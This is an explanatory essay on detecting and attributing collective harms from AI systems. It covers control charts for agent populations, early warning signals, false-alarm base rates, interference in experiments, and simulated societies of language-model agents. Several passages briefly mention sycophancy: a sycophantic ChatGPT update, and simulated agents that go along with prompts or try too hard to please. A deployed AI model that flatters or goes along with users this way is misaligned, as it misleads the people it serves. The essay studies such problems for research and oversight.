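The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. For example, recommenders seemed to broaden individual consumption until researchers tracked it over time. A baseline also becomes misleading when the people behind the data change. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe signs of the three problems increased, most sharply around June 2025. One possible reason is that better models gave users fewer basic failures to complain about.

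Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If the complaints fall to 250 and nothing else changes, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.7%, although the number of worrying conversations is the same. Sharma and colleagues found that the share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. They could not rule out a change in who gave ratings, and the trend alone cannot prove that newer models caused the rise.

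Factories have long used control charts to tell ordinary variation from a real change. Workers plot a measurement over time and investigate when it leaves a band around its usual value. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted this method to populations of AI agents that learn from one another:

1. At regular intervals, the monitor puts the same questions to every agent. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
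2. The monitor calculates how far apart any two sets of answers are, both between agents and between an agent's earlier and later answers.
3. From these distances it draws a map, much as one could reconstruct a map of a country from a table of distances between its cities. Each agent is a point that moves as its answers change.
4. The monitor then compares the whole cloud of points at each time with the clouds at other times and reduces the result to one number per time. These numbers form the summary track.
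5. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the track over a reference period. An alarm goes off when the track leaves the range from μ − kσ to μ + kσ.

A larger k reduces false alarms but makes missed changes more likely. If the track has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, then k = 2 allows values from 0.10 to 0.30, and k = 3 allows values from 0.05 to 0.35. A reading of 0.32 raises an alarm only with k = 2. If readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a daily check gives a false alarm about every three weeks with k = 2 and about once a year with k = 3. These rates are only a rough guide because, as Helm and colleagues acknowledge, real readings from learning agents are not independent.

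They tested the charts on five agents run by GPT-4o mini, each with a memory of questions and answers. Of 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, such as today's weather. The agents learned new answers by asking one another. When they could not replace outdated answers, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than guessing. Agents that could replace them did much better.

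This ordinary learning set off repeated alarms when the baseline was fixed to steps 100 to 300 of the run. The track stayed mostly within its limits when the baseline moved to cover the latest 200 steps. But a moving baseline can absorb a harm that develops slowly, because each small change becomes part of what counts as normal. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces some version of this trade-off.

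The trade-off matters less when the indicator measures harm instead of change. Drivers' routes may shift all the time, so a fixed baseline for routes would be useless. But a city wants total travel time to stay below its old level no matter how drivers adapt, so a fixed baseline is right for travel time, provided it dates from before the new link opened.

A control chart for agents can also miss changes that its questions don't cover. If no question concerns pricing, two selling agents could learn to charge more without the chart showing it. That would repeat OpenAI's mistake of having many tests but none for the harm that occurred. Since the track summarises the whole population, an alarm doesn't show which agents changed or whether the change is bad.

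### Warning signs before a tipping point

Control charts detect a change that has already begun. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that appear before a sudden collapse. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

The simplest model of this, which *Probabilistic early warning signals* sets out, is the autoregressive process

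xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + εₜ₊₁.

Here x is the system's distance from its usual state, ε is a new random disturbance at each step, and the carry-over a is the fraction of the old distance that remains. If the disturbances have variance σ² and x has settled into a steady pattern with variance V, then V must equal a²V + σ², because the old distance and the new disturbance are independent. Hence

V = σ²/(1 − a²).

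| Carry-over a | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance of x, if σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

The disturbances are equally large in every row, but they accumulate when the system recovers slowly. As *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) notes, the variance grows without limit as *a* approaches 1. The correlation between successive values, called lag-1 autocorrelation, equals *a*, so it also rises. Both measures are appealing largely because an observer can calculate them from past data without knowing how the system works.

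The earlier example of drivers choosing between two roads shows how the signs might appear in traffic and how they can mislead. The carry-over is −0.5 with 4,000 drivers and −0.875 with 5,000, which is just short of the number at which the equilibrium becomes unstable. If chance disturbances stay the same size, the variance rises from 1.33 to 4.3 times that of the disturbances, which is a useful warning. But the autocorrelation falls towards −1 because drivers overshoot, so someone watching for it to rise, as the standard method prescribes, would get no warning from it.

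*Human Values Matter* (2026) applied the autocorrelation test to communities of language-model agents. It reports an autocorrelation of 0.985 when the agents were given one set of values and 0.958 when they were given another, and treats the higher figure as a sign that a community is closer to a tipping point. In the simple model, a disturbance would take about 46 steps to shrink by half in the first community and 16 in the second. The paper compares two conditions but does not test whether the measure can give a timely warning.

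The evidence from other fields is discouraging. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five had an untreated mite infestation and eventually collapsed, and five received treatment. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. The variance and autocorrelation of these temperatures often rose before a collapse, but they also often rose in the colonies that survived.

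The researchers scored each sign by how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On the 20-minute data, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. Average temperature, which needs no theory of tipping points, scored highest at 0.66. Ten colonies are too few for precise scores, but the signs were no more practical in simulations, which don't have that limit. A year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant warning, and even in ideal conditions such a warning took about 1,600 days to emerge.

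A harmful collective change can be hard to recognise partly because a tipping point may affect only a small part of what observers measure. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyses a measurement that mixes a component approaching a tipping point with a stable one. As the first component nears its tipping point, its variance grows in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the remaining distance, while the stable component's variance stays constant.

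Suppose an alarm goes off when total variance has risen by 50%. If observers measure only the endangered component, the alarm goes off 56% of the way to the tipping point. If they also measure a stable component that starts with ten times as much variance, it goes off only when the system is almost 98% of the way there, so a lack of warning signs is weak evidence of safety.

False alarms also occur. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that variance and autocorrelation can both increase just because outside disturbances change, with no tipping point nearby. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

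Many collective harms don't involve this kind of tipping point. A sudden shock gives a system no time to slow down, and in the Braess network the harm begins when the authorities open a road, without an equilibrium gradually weakening first. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (2016) found no slowing before financial crashes, although prices did become more variable. Rising variability may therefore be worth watching in markets, but the usual theory doesn't explain it there.

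Online platforms can observe millions of users at once. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) examines warning signs, such as the variance across many parts of a network, that can be measured at a single moment and so don't require a long history of observations. The paper reports that these signs work better if observers first subtract each part's normal value. Otherwise, permanent differences between users could hide the change.

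### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and an indicator flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
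|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. The detector classifies about 99% of all conversations correctly, but harmless conversations are so common that even with a 1% error rate, false alarms far outnumber real ones.

These rates are realistic. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the most common severe problem, distortion of the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For a harm in 0.01% of messages, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms would be real. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate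 test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Applied to the 1,089 flagged conversations, another detector with the same accuracy would keep 81 of the real cases and only about 10 of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 harmful conversations, compared with 10 for the first check alone. Two similar language models may well misread the same conversations, in which case the second check would remove fewer false alarms.

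Whether 8% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. If a person reviews each flagged conversation, they will find about one real case in every 12, which may be reasonable for a threat to someone's life. But suspending every flagged user would be indefensible. Proverbio and colleagues similarly suggest that, for beehives, an unreliable warning a month ahead could still be useful if it prompts preventive action.

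For collective harms, the trend usually matters more than any single case, but false alarms obscure the trend too. If the harm doubles to two conversations in 1,000, the detector flags 1,178 conversations instead of 1,089, an increase of only 8%. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, with no additional harm, would increase the number of flagged conversations even more. More data can rule out chance as the cause of an increase, but not a slight change in the detector or in the way people write. A company can guard against this by regularly running the detector on a fixed set of conversations that people have already judged.

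Companies also test models on deliberately difficult conversations, because few real ones involve serious cases. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated tests rated 92% of a new GPT-5 version's responses as acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version. Such tests are good for comparing models, but OpenAI notes that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. They also cannot show whether a harm is becoming more common.

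Sensitivity is harder to check than the false-alarm rate, because the missed cases are among the conversations that nobody reviews. In the example, someone would have to read about 9,900 unflagged conversations to find one of the ten missed cases. For some harms, reading conversations one at a time would not be enough. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be spread over many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

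## Attributing a collective change to an AI system

A control chart can show that something has changed, but not why. If trips across a city take five minutes longer in the year after most drivers install a new navigation app, the app may be the cause, but so may roadworks or cheaper petrol. The app's effect is the difference between travel times with it and travel times in the same city and year without it. Nobody can observe the travel times without the app, which statisticians call the counterfactual, so statisticians have to estimate them from people or places that didn't have the app.

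When an AI system is released, there is often no unexposed group to compare its users with. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, reached ChatGPT's users in two days. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto for the quantitative study of collective behaviour, describes navigation systems, marketplaces and AI assistants as interventions at scale, "often without an untreated control group". A company can create a control group by giving the system to a random half of its users first, but this ordinary test can give badly wrong results for collective outcomes.

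### A test that finds jobs where there are none

Suppose 200 people are looking for work in a town with 100 vacancies, all of which employers will fill. A company gives a random half of the job seekers an AI assistant that improves their applications. Of the 100 people with the assistant, 60 find work, compared with 40 of the 100 without it. Comparing the two groups therefore shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But 100 people would also have found work if nobody had the assistant, and everyone's chance would have been 50%. The 20-point difference is the users' gain of 10 points plus the other job seekers' loss of 10.

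This is an example of interference, where treating one person in an experiment also changes other people's results. It ruins the comparison because the untreated group no longer shows what would have happened without the treatment.

In the example, a user is 1.5 times as likely to find work as a non-user. If that ratio stays the same when a share s of job seekers have the assistant, the proportion of non-users who find work is 0.5/(1 + 0.5s).

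| Share with the assistant | Users who find work | Non-users who find work | All job seekers who find work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% | 44% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 75% | 55% | 36% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | – | 50% |

Repeating the test with more people would not help, because the measured gain would be at least 18 points at every share in the table below full deployment. The last person without an assistant would find work only a third of the time. Everyone therefore has a good reason to use one, much as every driver in the Braess network has a reason to take the link.

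*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports a real experiment of this form. Among nearly half a million people on an online labour market, a randomly chosen group received algorithmic help with their résumés. Employers hired a larger share of this group than of the group without help. Comparing the two groups alone does not show how many of the extra hires would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Clearer résumés may also have helped employers fill some jobs that would have stayed empty.

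Interference does not necessarily hurt people who don't use the AI system. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) simulated markets in which only some customers had an AI assistant, to test whether sellers would recover their losses from the other customers. It found no such cost to those customers, and the results from thirty simulated markets put any cost at no more than about a dollar a day. Whether customers without an assistant lost or saved money depended on how high the sellers' fees were when the assistants were introduced.

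### Algorithms that learn from each other's data

Interference can also occur between people who never compete or meet. Platforms often test two recommenders on different users but train both on everyone's data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They analysed a test on a large recommender system in which some countries got an algorithm that favoured recently published content. Engagement with this content was also higher in the untreated countries whose users had previously consumed much the same content as treated users. Data from the treated users had evidently changed the recommendations there.

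*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that such a test can even favor the worse algorithm. As an invented example, suppose listeners like song A 50% of the time and song B 60% of the time. A "greedy" algorithm always plays the song with the best record so far. If B gets a few bad ratings at the start, the algorithm may play A forever and satisfy 50% of its listeners. A second algorithm plays a random song 10% of the time, so it keeps collecting ratings for both songs. It eventually plays B the rest of the time and satisfies 59.5%.

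If the two algorithms share data, the greedy one learns about B from the other's experiments without having to play A itself. It then satisfies 60% and wins the test by half a point. Once the company gives the greedy algorithm to everyone, the experiments stop, and another unlucky start can leave it stuck at 50%. Li and colleagues prove that, over T recommendations, a greedy algorithm's expected losses grow in proportion to T when it runs alone but stay below a fixed limit when it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm.

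The test still identifies the better algorithm if the other one does worse because it experiments too much. To tell the two cases apart, Li and colleagues suggest gradually moving more users to the apparent winner. If the average result for all users then gets worse, the company should distrust the test.

A more direct fix is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. Brennan and colleagues point out that this introduces another error, because algorithms perform worse with less data and the one with fewer users may be affected more. Separate training also doesn't address competition for the same jobs, houses or roads.

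### Randomising whole job markets

If people affect others in their own town but not in other towns, an experimenter can give the assistant to everyone in some towns and nobody in others. In the invented example, half the job seekers would find work in both kinds of town, so the test would correctly show no gain. Varying the share of people given the assistant from town to town can also separate the benefit to users from the effect on everyone else.

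*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in France that used this design but did not involve AI. The government paid private agencies to give intensive help to graduates under 30 who had been out of stable work for at least six months. The researchers arranged 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which eligible job seekers in each area would get the offer.

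Their main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. After eight months, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people without one in the same areas. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas where nobody got an offer. The net gain from an offer was therefore only about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

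This is strong evidence that the simple comparison was misleading, but weaker evidence about how many people lost a job to someone else. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and it did not clearly grow with the share treated, though it should have if the programme was displacing people. Crépon and colleagues attribute this to a lack of statistical power. Eligible graduates made up on average 19% of young job seekers, so raising their treated share from 25% to 75% affected less than a tenth of the young people looking for work. Some of the losses may also have fallen on less educated job seekers, whom the survey did not cover. The estimated losses were concentrated among men, and the researchers had no solid explanation for this.

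Displacement was clearest where jobs were scarce. According to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty policies, people without an offer in the most competitive job markets were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term employment than people in comparable areas without the programme. The direct gains had also disappeared twelve months after the offers, when people with and without one were equally likely to have a job.

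A Danish trial applied the same idea to automated advice. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, randomly varied the information that about 92,000 unemployed people saw on the official job website. Some saw how many vacancies matched their profile, some saw other occupations that might suit them, and some saw both. The software based its suggestions on the successful job changes of similar workers. The researchers also randomly varied the share of people in each region who received advice.

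In regions where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, those who got either vacancy information or suggested occupations worked and earned 8.5–9.5% more over the following year, but in regions where more than three quarters received it, they did no better than people without advice. A shorter account by the same researchers for IZA World of Labor reports only that hours worked rose by "more than 5%" in regions where fewer than half received advice, so the pattern is more certain than the exact figure.

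The harm fell on other users, because the software sent similar people towards the same vacancies. People without help did not lose out, unlike in France. If the researchers had ignored the differences between regions, they would have found only a small average effect and missed that a few users benefited greatly and that this benefit disappeared when nearly everyone used the system.

Randomising regions requires many separate markets, and 235 areas give much less precise results than thousands of independent people would. The areas must also be separate enough that people rarely compete across their boundaries. Crépon and colleagues assumed this was true of competition for jobs, and note that any competition across boundaries would have led them to underestimate the losses. Online markets have no obvious boundaries. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster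 Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pricing experiment on Airbnb that grouped similar listings and randomised the groups. This removed some of the bias but could not prevent all competition between groups.

### Switching a system on and off

If there is only one market, an experimenter can compare it with itself at different times. In a switchback experiment, the whole market repeatedly switches between using a system and not using it. Everyone is treated or untreated at the same time, so no treated participant gains at the expense of an untreated one.

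Experiments that alternate between two systems are difficult to interpret because effects carry over from one period to the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing company with two ways of assigning drivers. The simple method sends the nearest free driver, while the smarter one keeps drivers available where customers will soon need them. Just after a switch to the simple method, it benefits from the good driver positions the smarter method created. After a switch in the other direction, the smarter method starts with drivers poorly placed. The experiment can therefore severely underestimate the smarter method's advantage.

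Hu and Wager recommend discarding the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch. They assume that the influence of an earlier decision fades at least as fast as exp(−k/m), where k is the time since the decision and a larger m allows slower fading. If m is one hour, a burn-in of three hours leaves at most exp(−3), or about 5%, of the earlier influence. In a standard switchback, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, because the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length grows. With suitable burn-in periods, it takes only slightly more than four times as much.

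The assumption excludes effects that persist or accumulate, a serious limitation for the harms discussed earlier. Turning off a recommender for a day does not erase the habits and purchase records it has already influenced. A short trial can also end before the harm starts. A city that tested the new link in the Braess network only during the first days, when the average trip gets slightly shorter, would conclude that the link works.

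### Experiments on social media feeds

In the largest experiments on the social effects of algorithms, Meta and academic researchers altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and co-authors gave a random group a chronological feed in place of the usual ranking. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change measurably. In a related experiment with some 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and co-authors reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

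Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and co-authors published a ten-day experiment with about 1,250 users during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about 2 points colder.

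In a 2023 experiment published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and co-authors assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed made some political opinions more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow afterwards. This may explain the null results of 2020, since those users had spent years with ranked feeds before the researchers turned the ranking off. The explanation remains uncertain, however, because X in 2023 was a different platform with a different algorithm.

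The control group in 2020 also did not see Facebook's normal ranking throughout the study. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which changed the ordinary feed.

None of these experiments could show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed for years. Politicians and news organisations write for the ranking that most readers have, and changing it for a few thousand people gives them no reason to write differently. If ranking has made political posts angrier in general, both the treated and untreated groups see those posts, so comparing the groups does not reveal the effect. The null results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months has little effect on that person's polarisation, but poor evidence that feed ranking has not polarised society.

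### Who has the data

A platform can change feeds across whole countries, store what everyone saw and follow the results for years. Outsiders usually need its permission to do any of this. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of the 2020 studies, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta controlled so much of what the academics could do. Piccardi's browser extension needed no such permission, but it could only reorder posts for volunteers who installed it. Kertész and colleagues argue that researchers' access to data should not depend solely on companies' discretion or on personal connections.

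The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses part of this problem for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Companies must consider how their recommenders and other algorithms contribute to these risks. The Act also requires them to reduce the risks they find, including collective harms that arise without any illegal posts. But it does not require companies to demonstrate cause and effect, for example by withholding a new feature from some regions for comparison.

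The first large set of reports became public in late 2024. A coalition of civil-society organisations examined them and found little data that outsiders could use to check the companies' conclusions. The coalition also criticised the reports for concentrating on what users post and paying too little attention to platform design. Such a report can list polarisation as a risk without establishing whether the recommender increases it.

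Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data for studying these risks. They can ask a platform for data already publicly accessible on it, such as posts and their view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. The European Commission's rules mention A/B test results as an example, which could show outsiders what a platform knew before a launch.

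In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data. That December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Even full access would not supply the missing counterfactual, because Article 40 lets researchers see existing data but not order a new experiment.

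The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to the model instead of the platform. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can evaluate models itself, but independent researchers have no right to usage data comparable to the one in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. If two sellers use the same language model and their prices rise, the model's developer may never see the prices, and the sellers have little reason to share them.

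For agents on the open internet, there may be nobody who can collect the data needed for attribution. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation controls from networks where agents from many owners interact without a central authority. In such a network, each company can log what its own agents do, but no single party can see patterns across all the agents.

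Even combined logs would be of limited use unless each entry identified the agent behind it. Many agents have no verifiable identity, and an agent that has caused trouble can return under a new name. One owner can also pose as many different owners. Randomised tests would have the same problem, because an experimenter could not tell whether agents in the treated and untreated groups belonged to the same owner. Reid and colleagues describe proposals to map which agents influence which others and to look for dangerous concentrations of ability, but the infrastructure for this does not yet exist in open networks.

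## Forecasting with simulated societies

A researcher can run the same year twice in a computer model of a city, once with a new navigation app and once without it. An agent-based model is a program that simulates many agents choosing actions and responding to one another, and records what the whole population does. The agents traditionally followed short, fixed rules, but in recent simulated societies a language model generates each agent's actions.

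### Schelling's segregation model

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known agent-based model in 1971. It shows how neighbourhoods can become segregated even if everyone would be happy in a mixed one. Two kinds of people, X and O, live on a board of squares, and a person's neighbours are the people in the surrounding squares, up to eight in all. In the version used here, people are content if more than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. Anyone who is not content moves to the empty square with the highest share of neighbours of their own kind, choosing at random if there is a tie.

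Twelve people of two kinds, X and O, can live in a chequerboard pattern on a four-by-four board with the corners empty. Everyone is content, because 43% to 50% of each person's neighbours are of their own kind. Suppose the X and the O in the two middle squares of the second row then leave.

| Row | Start | After two moves | After four moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – O X – | O O X X | O O X X |
| 2 | O – – X | O – – X | O – – X |
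| 3 | X O X O | – O X – | O O X X |
| 4 | – X O – | – X O – | – – – – |

Only two of the remaining ten people are discontent, the X and the O at the ends of the third row. Each has three neighbours, only one of their own kind. The X moves to the top right corner, next to two other Xs, and the O moves to the top left. Their moves leave the X and the O in the bottom row, who were content before, with only one neighbour in three of their own kind. Once these two have also moved, everyone is content, with all the Os on the left and all the Xs on the right.

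The four moves raise the average share of neighbours of the same kind from 48% to 87%, although people wanted only a little more than 33%. On large boards that start randomly mixed, similar preferences typically raise the share from about half to more than 70%.

Someone who only read the rule would have little reason to expect segregation. The rule concerns one person's neighbours, and the mixed chequerboard satisfied it completely. Segregation arises because each move changes other people's neighbourhoods, and they may then move too. Predicting the final pattern requires following the moves in order, which a computer can do for a whole city.

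### How to build a society of language-model agents

Schelling's rule fits in a sentence, but no such rule covers how people argue about politics. A language model can replace the rule. The program describes a person and a situation in words, and the model's answer becomes the person's next action. Building a whole society this way involves five main steps:

1. **Persona.** Each agent needs a description. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, took the age, income, religion and party loyalty of real respondents from a large survey of American voters. A language model then expanded each record into a short biography.
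2. **Memory.** A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to store past events and include them in later prompts. The simulator that Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) present in *AgentSociety* keeps one log of what happens to an agent and another of the agent's thoughts about it.
3. **Environment.** The environment determines which actions are possible and what follows from them. AgentSociety has a city map, a social network and an economy with wages, prices and taxes.
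4. **Turn-taking.** The program decides who acts when. Larooij and Törnberg picked one user at random for each step, but a program can also let everyone act at once.
5. **Measurement.** Researchers calculate the collective outcome from the record of actions, or they give the agents a questionnaire.

Simulated societies still use ordinary formulas for some of their agents' choices. In AgentSociety, an agent that wants to visit a café picks one with a probability proportional to S/D^β, where S is the café's attractiveness, D is its distance and β sets how much distance matters. If β is 2 and one of two cafés is twice as attractive but twice as far away, it has half the other's weight and gets one visit in three on average.

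To test a policy, researchers run the simulated society several times unchanged and several times with one change, then compare the results. A company can test an AI system the same way before release, for example by giving the agents a new feed-ranking algorithm. Every agent can receive the change at once, so the comparison avoids the interference between treated and untreated users that can bias ordinary A/B tests.

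### Six reforms of social media

Larooij and Törnberg simulated a platform with 500 users for 10,000 steps, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Users could write posts about news headlines, repost each other's posts and follow one another. Each user's timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from other accounts, with a preference for posts that many users had already reposted.

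On the unreformed platform, about 92% of follows connected users on the same political side. The most-followed tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation that averaged 0.11 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 over five runs. The researchers then tested six reforms, also with five runs each.

| Reform | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effects |
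|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | Much more equal attention, but more influence for partisan users |
| Fewer heavily reposted posts | 132 | Somewhat more equal attention |
| More posts from the other side | 188 | Little change |
| More posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | Less advantage for partisan users, but slightly more concentrated attention |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | Little change, apart from more follows and reposts |
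| Hidden biographies | 192 | Little change |

No reform solved all three problems. The one that reduced political separation most, which favoured posts showing empathy and reasoning, only lowered the share of follows between users on the same side from 92% to 87%. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems may come from the basic design of social media and not mainly from ranking algorithms. Emotional reactions drive reposts, reposts determine who becomes visible, and visible users gain followers.

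Their results support this conclusion for political separation, which persisted when the platform showed the newest posts first, but less well for inequality. The paper describes its basic platform as free of recommendation algorithms and engagement optimisation, but half of each timeline favoured popular posts. Removing this preference cut the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, so ranking caused much of the inequality in their model.

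The researchers also treat the effects as upper bounds, because they made the reforms more drastic than a real platform would. This holds only if real people respond no more strongly than the simulated users. On a real platform, politicians and news organisations might adapt to the new ranking, which could make a reform more effective.

### A simulated city

AgentSociety can run more than 10,000 agents that work, shop, travel and send messages. Piao and colleagues report five million interactions, but this total is a poor measure of social activity because, of an agent's 492 interactions on a typical day, 466 retrieved information about the city and only 9 were messages to other agents.

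In one experiment, the agents discussed gun control. When they talked without interference, 39% became more extreme and 33% more moderate. Among agents who received only messages they already agreed with, 52% became more extreme. When the messages all came from the opposing side, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% changed sides.

Opposing messages are unlikely to sway everyone in a real population. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment by Nyhan and co-authors that found no such effect, although its change to people's feeds was much milder. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes mixed results from other experiments. Showing people opposing views on Twitter increased polarisation, while showing them news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced hostility between the parties.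 The simulation's result is therefore much more clear-cut than the evidence from people.

In another experiment, each agent received $1,000 a month. The agents spent more and became less depressed, and Piao and colleagues cite the similarity to a real trial in Texas as validation. This is a weak test, because almost any theory would predict that people with more money spend more. The simulation of Hurricane Dorian, which affected the south-eastern United States in 2019, was a better test. The share of agents who travelled fell from 70–90% to about 30% when the storm arrived and then recovered. This resembled location data from Columbia, South Carolina, although the simulation was less accurate at the height of the storm.

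Piao and colleagues also invited six research teams to design campaigns for greener travel and try them on 200 simulated residents of Beijing. All six campaigns strengthened the agents' environmental norms and reduced their emissions. The campaigns may have worked because language models tend to go along with what they are told, and the experiment had no human comparison to rule this out.

### The case for the method

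Supporters accept that such simulations have faults but expect to fix them. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify five challenges that they consider tractable. Three of these are that agents are too similar to one another, misrepresent particular groups and try too hard to please. The proposed remedies include basing agents on interviews with real people and asking the model to predict what a person would do. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Simulations are also cheap and let researchers test policies without harming anyone.

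The main evidence that interviews help comes from a Stanford University project that simulated about 1,000 Americans. Each agent received the transcript of a long interview with the person it imitated. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the November 2026 version of the study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), compares several kinds of agent on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

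| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Relative to people's own retest |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other surveys | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographic facts alone are enough to reach 76%, so the original 85% is a modest but real improvement. The later versions are close to the limit set by people's own inconsistency.

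Park and colleagues also measured eight ways in which simulated samples differ from real ones. For example, simulated people vary too little, and experiments on them produce exaggerated effects. Adding interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5% of these gaps, but it did not improve predictions of choices in economic games with real money, where the agents remained too rational. This is a serious weakness for forecasting collective harms, many of which arise from economic choices such as setting a price.

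### Accurate individuals in an inaccurate society

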